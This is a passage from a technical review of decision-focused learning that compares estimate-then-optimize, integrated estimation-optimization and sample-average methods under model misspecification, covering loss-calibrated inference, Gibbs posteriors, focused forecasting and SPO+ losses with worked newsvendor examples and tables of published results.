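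log G(h) ≥ E_q[ log p(θ | D) + log u(θ, h) − log q(θ) ] = −KL(q‖p) + E_q[log u(θ, h)].

Ordinary variational inference minimizes KL(q‖p). The calibrated version minimizes KL(q‖p) − E_q[log u(θ, h)], and since this depends on both q and h, the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Hold h fixed and choose the q in the family that minimizes KL(q‖p) − E_q[log u(θ, h)].
2. Hold q fixed and choose the h that maximizes E_q[log u(θ, h)].

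It stops when h no longer changes. If M is very large, log u hardly varies with θ, and the method reduces to ordinary variational inference.

Raising a lower bound on G does not always lead to the action with the highest G. The power plant is an example, though Lacoste-Julien and colleagues use it to explain their regret measure, not to test the algorithm. With the numbers above and M = 101, the algorithm keeps the plant running wherever it starts. If it starts from "shut down", the utility is the same at every temperature, so step 1 picks the normal distribution around 300. A meltdown is almost impossible under that distribution, so step 2 switches to "keep running". The next step 1 favours temperatures at which running is safe, which leaves q where it was. The utility term shifts q towards states in which the current action does well, so it can reinforce a mistake.

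Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their algorithm on classification with a Gaussian process, a flexible model for an unknown curve. They generated 100 data sets of 15 records each from this model, so the likelihood was correct. The loss for a false negative was always 1, while the loss for a false positive varied. They compared their algorithm with the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution fitted at the posterior's peak, and with expectation propagation, which tries to match the posterior more globally. The table shows the excess expected loss as a percentage of the worst possible, for test cases from the same range as the training cases.

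| Cost of a false positive | Laplace | Loss-calibrated | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 18.91 | 18.90 | 0.33 |

Calibration helped a little when the costs were unequal, but hardly at all in the most unequal case, where Laplace did worst. It improved on Laplace in nine of the 15 combinations of costs and test ranges and did worse in four. Expectation propagation, which ignores the loss, was the best method in 14 of the 15. Using a better general approximation therefore helped much more than calibrating a poor one. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues suggested calibrating expectation propagation as well, and Morais and Pillow (2022) developed such a method in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*.

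### Neural networks and continuous decisions

Large neural networks leave less choice, because every affordable approximation to the posterior over their weights is crude. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in training and again at prediction, so that repeated predictions vary. They add one penalty to the usual training loss:

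−Σᵢ log Σ_c u(hᵢ, c) · p(yᵢ = c | xᵢ, ω̂ᵢ).

Here hᵢ is the label currently chosen for case i, c runs over the possible labels, and ω̂ᵢ is the network after dropout. The penalty is small if the chosen labels have high expected utility under the network's predictions.

The largest test was on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel and the utility function gives more weight to labelling pedestrians, cyclists and cars correctly. It used 367 images for training and 233 for testing. The table compares the calibrated network with a standard one and with one whose training loss gives important classes more weight.

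| Network | Utility, most probable label | Utility, label with highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.619 | 0.676 |
| Weighted classes | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 |

The standard network gained 0.057 just from choosing labels by expected utility, which is the ordinary last step in Bayesian inference. Calibrated training added only 0.009 more, but the gain was concentrated in the classes that mattered. For pedestrians, the overlap between predicted and true pixels, as a share of all pixels in either, rose from 0.06 to 0.13. For cars it rose from 0.28 to 0.39, and for roads, pavements and trees it stayed about the same.

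Cobb and colleagues also tested networks of different sizes on handwritten digits, with a utility function that put most importance on recognizing 3s and 8s. With clean training labels, all three methods did about equally well. When they replaced half the labels with random ones, the calibrated network did best and the weighted one did worst. Their explanation is that weighting a class also makes the network fit that class's wrong labels more closely, whereas the utility penalty does not change the likelihood.

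Both papers assume a short list of possible actions. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, extend the method to decisions such as an order quantity, whose possible values cannot be listed. They draw parameters from q, draw outcomes from the model at those parameters, and average the decision's utility over the outcomes. They then adjust q and the decision together by gradient methods.

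They also point out that, with this bound, adding a constant to every utility changes q even though it does not change which decision is best. The effect of calibration is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero, and it vanishes as the constant grows. When the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, no constant makes the lowest utility zero. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues therefore set M to a high quantile of the losses from ordinary variational inference, or use a utility that declines exponentially with the loss.

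The gains were small. On a standard problem with noisy estimates of a treatment's effect in eight schools, calibration reduced the loss by about 1%, measured on the same eight data points used for fitting. On records of how often 1,000 users listened to 100 artists, with half the entries held out for testing, it reduced the loss by 1–4%. Ordinary variational inference was about ten times faster. An analyst could also use the extra time to improve the approximation, and Kuśmierczyk and colleagues say the two improvements are complementary.

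In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) leave the approximate posterior unchanged and correct its predictions afterwards, so their method works with any inference algorithm.

### A wrong likelihood

All these methods are designed to recover the decision that is optimal under the exact posterior. If the likelihood is wrong, that decision may be bad even when a method recovers it exactly.

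The posterior for an exponential model has a simple formula, so the shop with uniform demand between 0 and 100 doesn't need to approximate it. As records accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the same mean as ETO's estimate, and the shop again orders far too much. The posterior implies an expected cost of about 150 a day, but the actual cost would be about 100. The owner might therefore think she was doing well, although the right order would cost less than 50.

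Calibrating to the costs does not reveal the mistake, because the utility term averages the utility over outcomes that the model generates, not recorded ones. Under the exponential model, demand often exceeds 100. IEO uses the recorded demand instead.

To tell the two problems apart, the owner can recompute the same posterior with a slower, more accurate method. If the order changes, the approximation was the problem. If the order stays the same, but a different one would have cost much less on days she had set aside, the problem is probably the likelihood.

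### The Gibbs posterior

The Bayesian counterpart of IEO replaces the likelihood with the recorded loss:

π_ω(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) · exp( −ω · Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) ).

In the shop, ℓ(θ, z) is the cost of placing the order that θ leads to on a day when demand is z. Values of θ that would have led to expensive orders lose probability, even if they describe demand well. The positive number ω sets how quickly this happens. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and ω = 1, the formula gives the ordinary posterior.

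Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior. Jiang and Tanner studied it in 2008, and Bissiri, Holmes and Walker made it a general framework for updating beliefs in 2016. Among all distributions over θ, it minimizes ω times the expected total loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, so ω determines how much a move away from the prior must reduce the expected loss to be justified. As in ordinary Bayesian updating, if ω is fixed, updating on Monday's records and then on Tuesday's gives the same result as updating on both at once.

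Under suitable conditions, the Gibbs posterior concentrates on the best-in-class θ* as the amount of data goes to infinity, for any fixed ω above zero. The choice of ω still matters when data are limited, and there is no longer a likelihood to determine it.

For the shop with uniform demand, the Gibbs posterior for the order is roughly normal in large samples, centred on the IEO order with variance 5/(ωn). The IEO order varies between samples with variance 475/n. With 100 records and ω = 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.22 units, but the order is typically off by about 2.2. If the shop entered its costs in pennies instead of pounds and kept ω = 1, the posterior standard deviation would shrink to 0.022, even though the data hadn't changed. The two variances are equal only when ω = 1/95, which the shop can't calculate without estimating the density of demand near the best order. With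 several parameters, a single ω usually cannot match the whole covariance matrix.

*Focused Bayesian Prediction* (Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier, 2019) lists several proposals by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker for choosing ω. The analyst can put a prior on ω, set it to balance the expected losses from the prior and the data, or set it so that intervals contain the target as often as they should. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues mainly want good forecasts, so they require only that ω converge to a positive constant as the data grow. They prove that the forecast then converges to the one from a non-Bayesian fit to the same criterion.

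### Focused prediction

Their criterion is a scoring rule, which gives a forecast distribution a score once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution. The log of the forecast density at the outcome is a proper score, and using it with ω = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference. Another proper score is the censored score, which an analyst can use if she cares only about some region of outcomes, such as the lowest 10% of returns. It equals the log of the forecast density at the outcome if the outcome falls inside the region, and otherwise the log of the total probability that the forecast gave to outcomes outside it.

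The review *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022) points out that "loss" in this work means loss of predictive accuracy. Focused prediction is therefore a compromise between ETO and IEO. It fits the part of the distribution that the decision depends on, but not the decision itself.

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues simulated 2,500 daily financial returns with changing volatility and a long lower tail. They fitted three models, none of them correct. ARCH lets today's variance depend on yesterday's surprise, GARCH lets it also depend on yesterday's variance, and both assume normal shocks. The third model mixes GARCH with a skewed version of ARCH and is closest to the true process. The table shows average censored scores over 2,000 one-day forecasts, where higher is better.

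| Model | Lowest 10%, ordinary | Lowest 10%, focused | Highest 10%, ordinary | Highest 10%, focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | −0.409 | −0.394 | −0.275 | −0.240 |
| GARCH | −0.394 | −0.384 | −0.275 | −0.235 |
| Mixture | −0.390 | −0.387 | −0.245 | −0.241 |

Focusing helped most in the upper tail of the two cruder models, and it helped less when the model was more accurate. A normal curve is symmetric, so it cannot match both the long lower tail and the short upper tail of returns. Under ordinary inference with ARCH, returns exceeded the forecast 90th percentile on only 6.2% of days instead of 10%, so the forecast was too high. Focusing on the top fifth of returns raised this share to 10.4%.

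Fitting a model to the wrong region of returns lowered its score far more than fitting it to the right region raised it. When Loaiza-Maya and colleagues fitted ARCH to the highest 10% of returns, its score for the lowest 10% fell from −0.409 to −1.416.

The method also did well on real data. For 2,000 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, the ARCH forecast of the 10th percentile was too low under ordinary inference, with 8.1% of returns below it instead of 10%. Focusing raised this to 9.6%. At the 90th percentile, focusing raised the share of returns above the forecast from 6.0% to 7.8%, still clearly short of 10%. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues also used 23,000 annual series from the M4 forecasting competition, fitting one of its leading models to the competition's own measure of interval accuracy. This almost always beat fitting the same model by maximum likelihood.

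*Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021) applies variational inference to this kind of posterior. It changes the likelihood to deal with misspecification and then approximates the resulting posterior, so an analyst can face both misspecification and approximation error.

### When focusing pays

Focusing may not be worthwhile even when the model is wrong. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) shows this without a prior, by choosing the parameters that maximize each score directly. It fits a normal ARCH model to at least 1,000 simulated returns and scores it on 5,000 more. The model is correct in one simulation. In the others, volatility follows GARCH and shocks have a Student t distribution, whose tails are heavier when it has fewer degrees of freedom. The table shows the score for the lowest 10% of returns.

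| True shocks | Mean in the fitted model | Fitted by likelihood | Fitted to the lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (model correct) | free | −0.376 | −0.377 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | free | −0.568 | −0.520 |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | free | −0.533 | −0.530 |
| t, 30 degrees of freedom | free | −0.525 | −0.524 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | fixed at 0 | −0.568 | −0.565 |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | fixed at 0 | −0.533 | −0.534 |

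If the mean is free, the fit can shift the whole normal curve so that its lower tail resembles the true one. The shift worsens the fit in the upper tail, where the score falls from −0.574 to −0.960 with 3 degrees of freedom. If the mean is fixed at zero, the fit can change only the variance, which affects both tails alike, and the advantage almost disappears. A fit to the *highest* 10% of returns then scores −0.564 on the lowest 10%, slightly better than the fit to the lowest 10%.

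Fixing the mean at zero adds no new error to the model, because zero is the true mean in these simulations, but it removes the parameter that focusing relies on. Martin and colleagues conclude that focusing helps more when the model is more wrong, but only if the model is flexible enough to produce predictions that score well. IEO had the same limit in the five-product shop, where a single θ could not correct five wrong standard deviations.

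### What the probabilities mean

An ordinary posterior gives the probabilities of different values of mean demand, given the owner's prior and model, but a Gibbs posterior does not. When demand is uniform with a mean of 50, the Gibbs posterior concentrates around the same values of θ as IEO, which are 31.7 if a missing unit costs 19 and 72.1 if it costs 1. Two owners with the same prior and the same records would therefore give very different probabilities that θ is above 50, only because their costs differ.

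Loss-calibrated approximations have a similar problem. The normal distribution with mean 310 and standard deviation 40 leads the power plant's operator to the correct decision, which is to shut down. But it gives a 24% chance of a temperature between 330 and 370, while the exact posterior gives about 0.1%. An operator who reused the approximation for another decision, such as which cooling system to start, could make a serious mistake.

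The defence of Gibbs posteriors is that when the likelihood is wrong, the ordinary posterior doesn't express the owner's beliefs either. If she knows that demand is not exponential, she doesn't believe that any value of θ is true. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues therefore deny that ordinary Bayesian inference remains the "gold standard" under misspecification. With a well-chosen ω, the Gibbs posterior can still express uncertainty about which θ would lead to the cheapest orders. But, as with IEO, the owner has to refit it whenever her costs change.

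## How wrong a model must be before the ranking changes

In the 2023 theorems of Elmachtoub and colleagues, ETO ranks first if the model is correct and last if it has any error. Every model has some error, so an analyst who took the theorems literally would never use ETO.

The ranking flips because the 2023 theory holds the model's error fixed while the number of records grows without limit. Sampling error then disappears, and even a tiny model error determines the ranking. With 100 records, sampling error may matter far more.

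### A small error in the shop

Suppose demand in the shop is exponential with mean 50, except that on one day in 30, demand is about 50 instead of about 100. At the usual costs of 1 and 19, the best order is still 149.8 units, because the change does not affect how often demand exceeds that level. But mean demand falls by 50/30, or 1.67 units, so ETO's order converges to 144.8, 5 units too low.

Regret near the best order is about the squared error in the order divided by 100, so ETO's regret converges to 0.25 a day. Sampling error adds about 217/n. IEO's regret converges to zero because the exponential class can produce any order, but sampling error adds about 475/n. The two methods have equal regret at about 1,000 records, or nearly three years of daily data. The table gives large-sample approximations.

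| Records | Expected regret, ETO | Expected regret, IEO | Chance of regret above 0.1, ETO | Same, IEO | Chance of regret above 4, ETO | Same, IEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 84% | 88% | 20% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 69% | 65% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 89% | 15% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 100 records, ETO is better at every level of regret. With 1,000, the two methods have nearly equal average regret, but ETO is less likely to have a large regret and IEO is more likely to have a very small one. With 10,000, ETO's regret stays near 0.25.

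### Two measures of model error

In their 2025 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues compare ETO and IEO at a finite number of records. They measure the model's error in two ways. The first is the extra true cost of ETO's limiting decision over the best in class:

δ = V(w(θ_KL)) − V(w(θ*)).

In the example above, δ is 0.25. The other measure, B₀, describes how far the truth is from the model class. It is an upper limit on how much the curvatures of the log-likelihood and the cost, and the variances of their slopes, differ between the true distribution and the closest fitted one. Together, these curvatures and variances determine the sampling errors of ETO and IEO. If the model is right, δ is zero and B₀ can be set to zero.

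A badly wrong model can still have a small δ, but a small δ is not enough to make ETO the better method. When demand was uniform between 0 and 100 and each unit of unmet demand cost 4, the exponential model happened to give nearly the right order, so δ was only 0.006. But uniform demand varies less than exponential demand with the same mean, and its density near the best order is higher, so the usual comparison of sampling errors does not apply. ETO's expected regret is about 0.006 + 54/n and IEO's is about 40/n, so IEO would be better even if δ were zero.

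### The double benefit of IEO

Conventional learning theory gives an upper bound on the regret of IEO, but its central inequality holds for every parameter in the class, including the one that ETO picks. It is too loose to show which method is better. Elmachtoub and colleagues instead expand each regret in powers of 1/√n:

- ETO: κ_ETO + S/√n + Q_ETO/n
- IEO: κ_IEO + Q_IEO/n

κ_ETO and κ_IEO are the regrets with unlimited data, so their difference is δ. S is a normal variable with mean zero, and Q_ETO and Q_IEO are random terms that depend on the squared estimation errors.

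IEO has no 1/√n term because θ* minimizes the true cost within the class. The cost is flat there, so a small error in θ changes it only through the square of the error. At θ_KL the cost usually slopes, and an error in θ raises or lowers it directly. In the shop, if sampling error moves the ETO order by e, regret is

(e − 5)²/100 = 0.25 − 0.1e + e²/100.

With 10,000 records, e has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the middle term typically adds or subtracts about 0.15, and the last term adds about 0.02 on average.

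Under some regularity conditions, IEO is at least as good as ETO in both leading terms, whatever the model. Elmachtoub and colleagues call this a "universal double benefit". The benefit in the 1/√n term is limited because S averages zero, so S makes ETO's regret more variable but does not raise its average.

ETO can have the advantage only in the 1/n term. If the model is right, the other terms vanish and the 2023 ranking holds. If B₀ is small enough, Q_ETO is still stochastically smaller than Q_IEO, so this part of the comparison changes gradually as the model becomes wrong. If B₀ is large, neither is stochastically smaller in general, as the uniform example shows.

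### Which method has the lighter tail

The total regret depends on all these terms. Elmachtoub and colleagues compare the chance that each method's regret reaches a level t. When t is below κ_IEO, both chances are 1. The table summarizes the rest of their comparison. Each statement in it holds up to an error that vanishes as the number of records grows.

| Model error | Levels between κ_IEO and κ_ETO | Levels above κ_ETO |
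|---|---|---|
| δ well above 0 | ETO almost certainly reaches them and IEO almost never does | IEO is no more likely to reach them than ETO |
| δ and B₀ both close to 0 | same as above | at high levels only, ETO is no more likely to reach them than IEO |
| δ = 0, B₀ close to 0 | no such levels | ETO is no more likely to reach them than IEO |
| δ = 0, B₀ = 0 | no such levels | ETO is less likely to reach them than IEO |

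In a slightly wrong model, then, ETO's remaining advantage is that it avoids very large regrets. How large they have to be depends on δ and on how much smaller ETO's sampling error is. With one parameter, the theorem covers levels above

κ_IEO + δ · A_IEO/(A_IEO − A_ETO),

where A_ETO and A_IEO are the averages of Q_ETO and Q_IEO. For the shop, this is 0.25 · 475/(475 − 217), or about 0.46. Because of the remaining error in the bound, the actual crossing can be higher. With 1,000 records it is at about 0.9.

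The vanishing errors also matter for the middle column. In the shop, the level 0.1 lies between the two limits, 0 and 0.25, yet with 100 records ETO is slightly less likely than IEO to exceed it. The table's statement becomes accurate only once ETO's lasting error is several times its sampling error.

The bounds hold for any number of records, but they contain constants that an analyst would not know. Part of the error bound scales as q^(9/4)/√n, where q is the number of parameters and n is the number of records, so doubling q would require about 23 times as many records to keep that part the same size. The theorems are more useful for understanding what affects the ranking than for choosing a method for a particular business.

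Elmachtoub and colleagues conclude that under misspecification any advantage of ETO is relatively minor and requires restrictive conditions. That is a fair description of large samples, but with 100 records ETO halves the shop's average regret even though its model is wrong.

### Letting the error shrink with the data

Lan and colleagues take a different approach that also includes SAA. They let the model's error shrink as the number of records grows, a device called local misspecification. To first order, the true density is

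q(z) = p(z; θ₀) · (1 + t · u(z)), with t = n^(−a).

The function u is the direction of the error. It is positive at demand values that are more common than the model predicts and negative at values that are less common, and it averages zero under the model. The number t is the size of the error, and a (α in the paper) determines how fast the error shrinks.

Lan and colleagues use this device to keep both kinds of error visible in the large-sample limit. They warn against taking it literally, since demand does not really become more exponential when a shop collects more records. Sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the value of a determines which error dominates. Each list in the table runs from lowest to highest, and ties are possible.

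| Regime | Bias | Variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, a above 1/2 | negligible for all | ETO, IEO, SAA | ETO, IEO, SAA |
| Balanced, a = 1/2 | SAA, IEO, ETO | ETO, IEO, SAA | no general order |
| Severe, a below 1/2 | SAA, IEO, ETO | negligible for all | SAA, IEO, ETO |

A sentence in the paper puts ETO ahead of IEO in the severe regime, but the theorem it describes puts IEO ahead.

Bias here means the lasting error in the decision caused by the wrong model. SAA has none to first order because it does not use the model. IEO's bias never worsens the objective more than ETO's does, because IEO converges to the best decision in the class. The variances rank in the same order as when the model is exactly right.

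In the balanced regime, the decision's error multiplied by √n approaches a normal variable whose mean is the bias. For a single decision, this gives

expected regret ≈ ½ V″(w*) · (variance + bias²).

The method with the lowest sum wins, and that can be any of the three.

### Deriving the bias

The influence function of a method, IF(z), is the rate at which its limiting decision changes when a small share of the probability moves to the value z. In the shop with exponential demand and mean 50, ETO orders ln 20 times the average, so

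IF_ETO(z) = ln 20 · (z − 50).

SAA responds only to whether demand is above or below the best order:

IF_SAA(z) = −50 if z is below 149.8, and +950 if z is above it.

The bias follows in three steps:

1. The true density differs from the model's by t · u(z) · p(z; θ₀). Adding up the effect of this difference over all z, a method's limiting decision moves by t · E[u(z) · IF(z)], where the average is taken under the model.
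2. The best decision also moves, because the truth has changed. SAA converges to the best decision under any distribution, so the best decision moves by t · E[u(z) · IF_SAA(z)].
3. The bias is the difference between the two movements:

bias = t · E[ u(z) · (IF(z) − IF_SAA(z)) ].

On one day in 30, the shop's demand was 50 instead of 100. ETO's influence function is about 150 lower at 50 than at 100, so its order falls by 150/30, or 5 units. SAA's influence function is the same at both values, so the best order does not change, and ETO's bias is −5 units.

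An error does more harm when it moves demand from one side of the best order to the other. Suppose that on one day in 100, demand is 200 instead of 100. SAA's influence function rises by 1,000, so the best order rises by about 10 units. ETO's rises by 300, so its order rises by only 3. ETO's order is therefore about 7 units too low, even though this error affects fewer than a third as many days as the earlier one.

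Lan and colleagues also show that ETO's influence function is a projection of SAA's. In the shop, SAA's function is a step, and ETO's is the straight line that is the least-squares fit to that step. The line varies less from day to day than the step, so ETO has the lower variance. The gap between the line and the step also produces the bias. IEO's influence function is SAA's restricted to the directions in which the parameters can move the decision. With one product there is no restriction, so IEO and SAA have the same influence function.

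### Errors that do no harm

The formula implies that a model can be wrong without affecting the decision to first order, whenever the direction u is uncorrelated with the difference between the influence functions. Lan and colleagues show that this holds, whatever the cost, when u is a weighted sum of the components of the score, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ. The true distribution then departs from the model class in a direction in which changing θ also moves the model, so the change in ETO's estimate of θ corrects the decision.

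In their example, the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The true density is proportional to

(1 + tz) · e^(−z²/2)

where 1 + tz is positive, and zero elsewhere. It is not normal for any t above zero, because a normal density is never zero. At θ₀ = 0, the score is z, which is also the direction of the error. The density of a normal distribution with mean t equals the standard normal density times

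1 + tz + t²(z² − 1)/2 + …

The distribution therefore matches the true one up to terms of order t². ETO estimates the mean, which is about t, and so selects this distribution.

The remaining error matters little. If z is demand measured from its usual level and the shop again wants the 95th percentile, then with t = 0.1 ETO converges to an order of 1.745, while the best order is 1.737. This difference produces a regret of about 0.00006. Sampling error adds about 1/n to ETO's regret, so the model error would matter as much only once the shop had about 17,000 records.

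An error of the same size in another direction is much worse. The direction u(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 has the same average square as z but makes demand more spread out. The mean does not change, so ETO still orders 1.645, while the best order rises to about 1.758. Regret is about 0.014, over 200 times as much, and fewer than 100 records are enough for it to exceed the regret from sampling error.

This result concerns only first-order bias, so a large error in a harmless direction can still cause noticeable regret. Whether a direction outside the span of the score is harmless can also depend on the cost function.

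### When IEO is the best compromise

IEO can beat both other methods only in the balanced regime, and only when there are several decisions to make. In the earlier example of the shop with five products, mean demand for product j is jθ, a missing unit costs 5 and a leftover unit costs 1. This time, the shop wrongly believes that every standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1.

ETO estimates the means correctly, so it orders about 0.097 units too much of every product. IEO lowers θ slightly, which removes most of the excess for products with a large j but cannot remove it for all five. SAA does not use the model and has no bias. Adding the regret from these biases to the regret from sampling error gives the following expected regrets.

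| Records | ETO | IEO | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.834 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The model's error is the same in every row. ETO is best up to about 30 records, IEO from there to about 1,000, and SAA after that. IEO does well in the middle because it removes over 80% of the regret caused by the wrong standard deviation and still has much less sampling error than SAA.

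Lan and colleagues tested their theory on a similar newsvendor problem, with the same normal model but a cost of 5 for each leftover unit and 1 for each missing unit. They set a to 0.1, 0.5 and 2, and tried two directions of error. One is the squared demands for all products multiplied together, and the other uses squared deviations from mean demand instead.

With a = 2, ETO had the lowest regret and SAA the highest. With a = 0.1, the order reversed. In the balanced case, a = 0.5, IEO had the lowest regret in both directions tested. The results for a = 0.1 and a = 2 support the theorems, but the theory does not predict that IEO will always win in the balanced case. ETO would stay ahead if the model were wrong in a direction that does not harm it, and a larger error of the kind tested could favour SAA.

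The experiment also has a problem with its true distribution, which the paper obtains by multiplying the normal density by e^(t·u(z)). With more than one product, both choices of u make this expression grow so fast that the total probability is infinite. The simulations presumably used a modified or truncated version, so it is hard to know exactly how large the errors were.

### What the data can reveal

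The exponent a describes what happens along a sequence of growing samples, so no single data set has a true value of a. A shop has only one sample and one model error. Its analyst can instead try to estimate how large a method's bias is compared with its sampling error, which is what matters in practice.

In the shop with one product, the natural estimate of ETO's bias is the ETO order minus the SAA order. If demand is nearly exponential, this estimate has a standard error of about 158/√n. With 1,000 records, that is 5 units, the same as the bias at which ETO and IEO break even. The break-even bias is one standard error from zero however many records the shop has, because the methods tie when ETO's squared bias equals the difference between their variances, which is also the variance of the estimated bias. If the shop switched to IEO whenever the two orders differed by more than one standard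 error, it would switch 32% of the time even if the exponential model were exactly right.

Comparing actual costs on held-out days is even less informative for small errors. Two orders 5 units apart differ in expected cost by 0.25 a day here, but the difference on a single day has a standard deviation of about 22. The shop would need about 30,000 days to detect the gap at two standard errors.

A better test of the model can't fully solve the problem. Lan and colleagues use a standard result about the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the true distribution fits the records than the model does. In the balanced regime, this ratio approaches a normal variable with variance E[u²] instead of growing with the number of records. If E[u²] is 1, the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the error only 26% of the time, even if the analyst knows θ₀ and the exact direction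 of the error. An error that makes ETO and IEO tie in the shop can be this hard to detect. Errors confined to a narrow range of demand are easier to find if she thinks to look there.

Severe errors are easier to detect. In the example with uniform demand, ETO ordered far more than the highest demand on record, and a few dozen records would be enough to make this obvious. A clear gap between the ETO and SAA orders is therefore good evidence against ETO, but a small gap does not show that the model is right.

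The analyst can also calculate influence functions from the fitted model to work out which errors would matter before she knows whether they exist. In the shop, moving a day's demand from 100 to 200 biases ETO nearly five times as much as moving it from 100 to 50. If she knows that a festival brings unusual crowds on a few days a year, she has a reason to distrust ETO, even if she has too few records to detect the error. She should also repeat the comparison as records accumulate, since an error that was harmless with 100 records may determine the ranking with 10,000.

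## Flexible models and trainable losses

IEO has the advantage when the model is wrong and the analyst keeps it anyway. Often she could instead fit a more flexible model by least squares. Exact IEO may also be too hard to compute, in which case she has to minimize a substitute for the recorded cost.

### Three models of the same grid

Hu and colleagues tested both possibilities in a simulation. A driver crosses a 5 × 5 grid with 40 roads, and the expected cost of each road is a degree-5 polynomial in five features. They used 50 to 1,000 records and averaged the regret over 50 simulated data sets. Exact IEO was infeasible, so they used SPO+, a convex substitute designed by Elmachtoub and Grigas.

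| Model | Terms | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|
| Correct linear | the 31 products of features that span the true costs | ETO |
| Wrong linear | the five features themselves | SPO+ |
| Gaussian kernel | a flexible smooth function | ETO |

With the wrong linear model, SPO+ beat ETO, but SPO+'s regret could still be high. With the kernel model, ETO's regret approached zero and was only slightly higher than with the correct linear model. The kernel result is more useful in practice because an analyst rarely knows which 31 terms to include.

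This experiment suits flexible models because the polynomial is smooth and there are only five features. The kernel version of SPO+ was also so slow to solve that Hu and colleagues switched to stochastic gradient descent for datasets with more than 500 records. Some of its extra regret may therefore come from incomplete training.

A smaller problem from *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) shows how a richer model removes the error step by step. An analyst sees a feature x, uniform between 0 and 2, and decides whether to act. Doing nothing costs 0, while acting costs an average of 2 − 4x when x is below 0.55 and −0.2 when it is higher, so she should act whenever x is above 0.5. A downward-sloping line that crosses zero at 0.5 gives the right decision everywhere, but least squares does not find it. The table shows separately calculated results for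 ETO with unlimited data.

| Model fitted by least squares | Acts when x is | Regret, as a share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | above 1.14 | 42% |
| Quadratic | between 0.72 and 1.90 | 20% |
| Cubic | above 0.58 | 4% |

Replacing the straight line with a cubic adds two coefficients and removes nine-tenths of the regret, even though the least-squares fit still doesn't account for the decision. IEO would remove all of the regret with the straight line. On a small data set, the extra coefficients also add sampling error, so the cubic may not be the best choice.

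### Why the convex substitute loses its guarantee

As in the earlier two-road example, the recorded cost stays constant until the recommended route switches, then jumps. The slope of the IEO objective is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient methods don't work. Elmachtoub and Grigas also showed that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

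SPO+ replaces the jumps with a convex function. If the model predicts costs ŷ, the recorded costs are y, and w(y) is the route that would have been best in hindsight, the loss is

max over w of (y − 2ŷ)ᵀw + 2ŷᵀw(y) − yᵀw(y).

This is never below the regret on that record. In the earlier problem with two roads, where Y is a single number and its sign determines the better road, the formula reduces to

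2 · max(0, |y| − 2ŷ · sign(y)).

The SPO+ loss is zero only if the prediction has the right sign and is at least half as large as the recorded value. A prediction with the right sign that is too small incurs a loss even though it leads to the right road, so SPO+ depends on the size of the predictions as well as the decisions they lead to.

Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimizing the expected SPO+ loss gives optimal decisions under certain conditions, mainly that the prediction class contains the true mean costs f* and that costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean. Under symmetry, predicting the mean minimizes the expected loss at each x, so if the class contains f*, that function minimizes the loss at every x. Otherwise, minimizing the overall loss means accepting a higher loss at some values of x to get a lower one at others, and the resulting function may not give the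 decisions with the lowest expected cost.

The two-road problem shows the effect. In the misspecified version, the expected Y is 2x when x is positive and x when x is negative, but the model is x − θ. The noise has variance 1. The following results for the three methods, again from a separate calculation, assume unlimited records.

| Fitted by | θ | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.25 | 0.031 |
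| SPO+ | −0.20 | 0.020 |
| IEO | 0 | 0 |

SPO+ removes only about a third of the regret that IEO would remove, even though the noise is symmetric. As the noise increases, its θ moves closer to the least-squares θ. With no noise, it finds the right θ.

The guarantee holds only when the model class is right, and in that case ETO's regret shrinks faster. The main reason to use IEO is that the class may be wrong, and then the guarantee fails. Hu and colleagues make the same point, but they also describe the integrated method as achieving best-in-class performance with their wrong linear model. In their experiment SPO+ beat ETO, but it has no guarantee of reaching the best in class with that model.

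### Perturbation-gradient losses

Gupta and Huang build a loss that does approach the best in class when the model is wrong. Let V(t) be the lowest total cost of any route if the predicted road costs are t:

V(t) = min over w of tᵀw = tᵀw(t).

Now add a small multiple λ of the recorded costs y to the predictions. If the best route is unique, it stays the same for small enough λ, so

V(t + λy) = tᵀw(t) + λ · yᵀw(t).

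The slope in λ at zero is yᵀw(t), which is exactly the recorded cost of the route that the prediction induces. This is a case of a general result called Danskin's theorem. The recorded cost jumps as t changes, but V is continuous, so Gupta and Huang replace the slope with a difference over a small step h:

[V(t) − V(t − hy)] / h.

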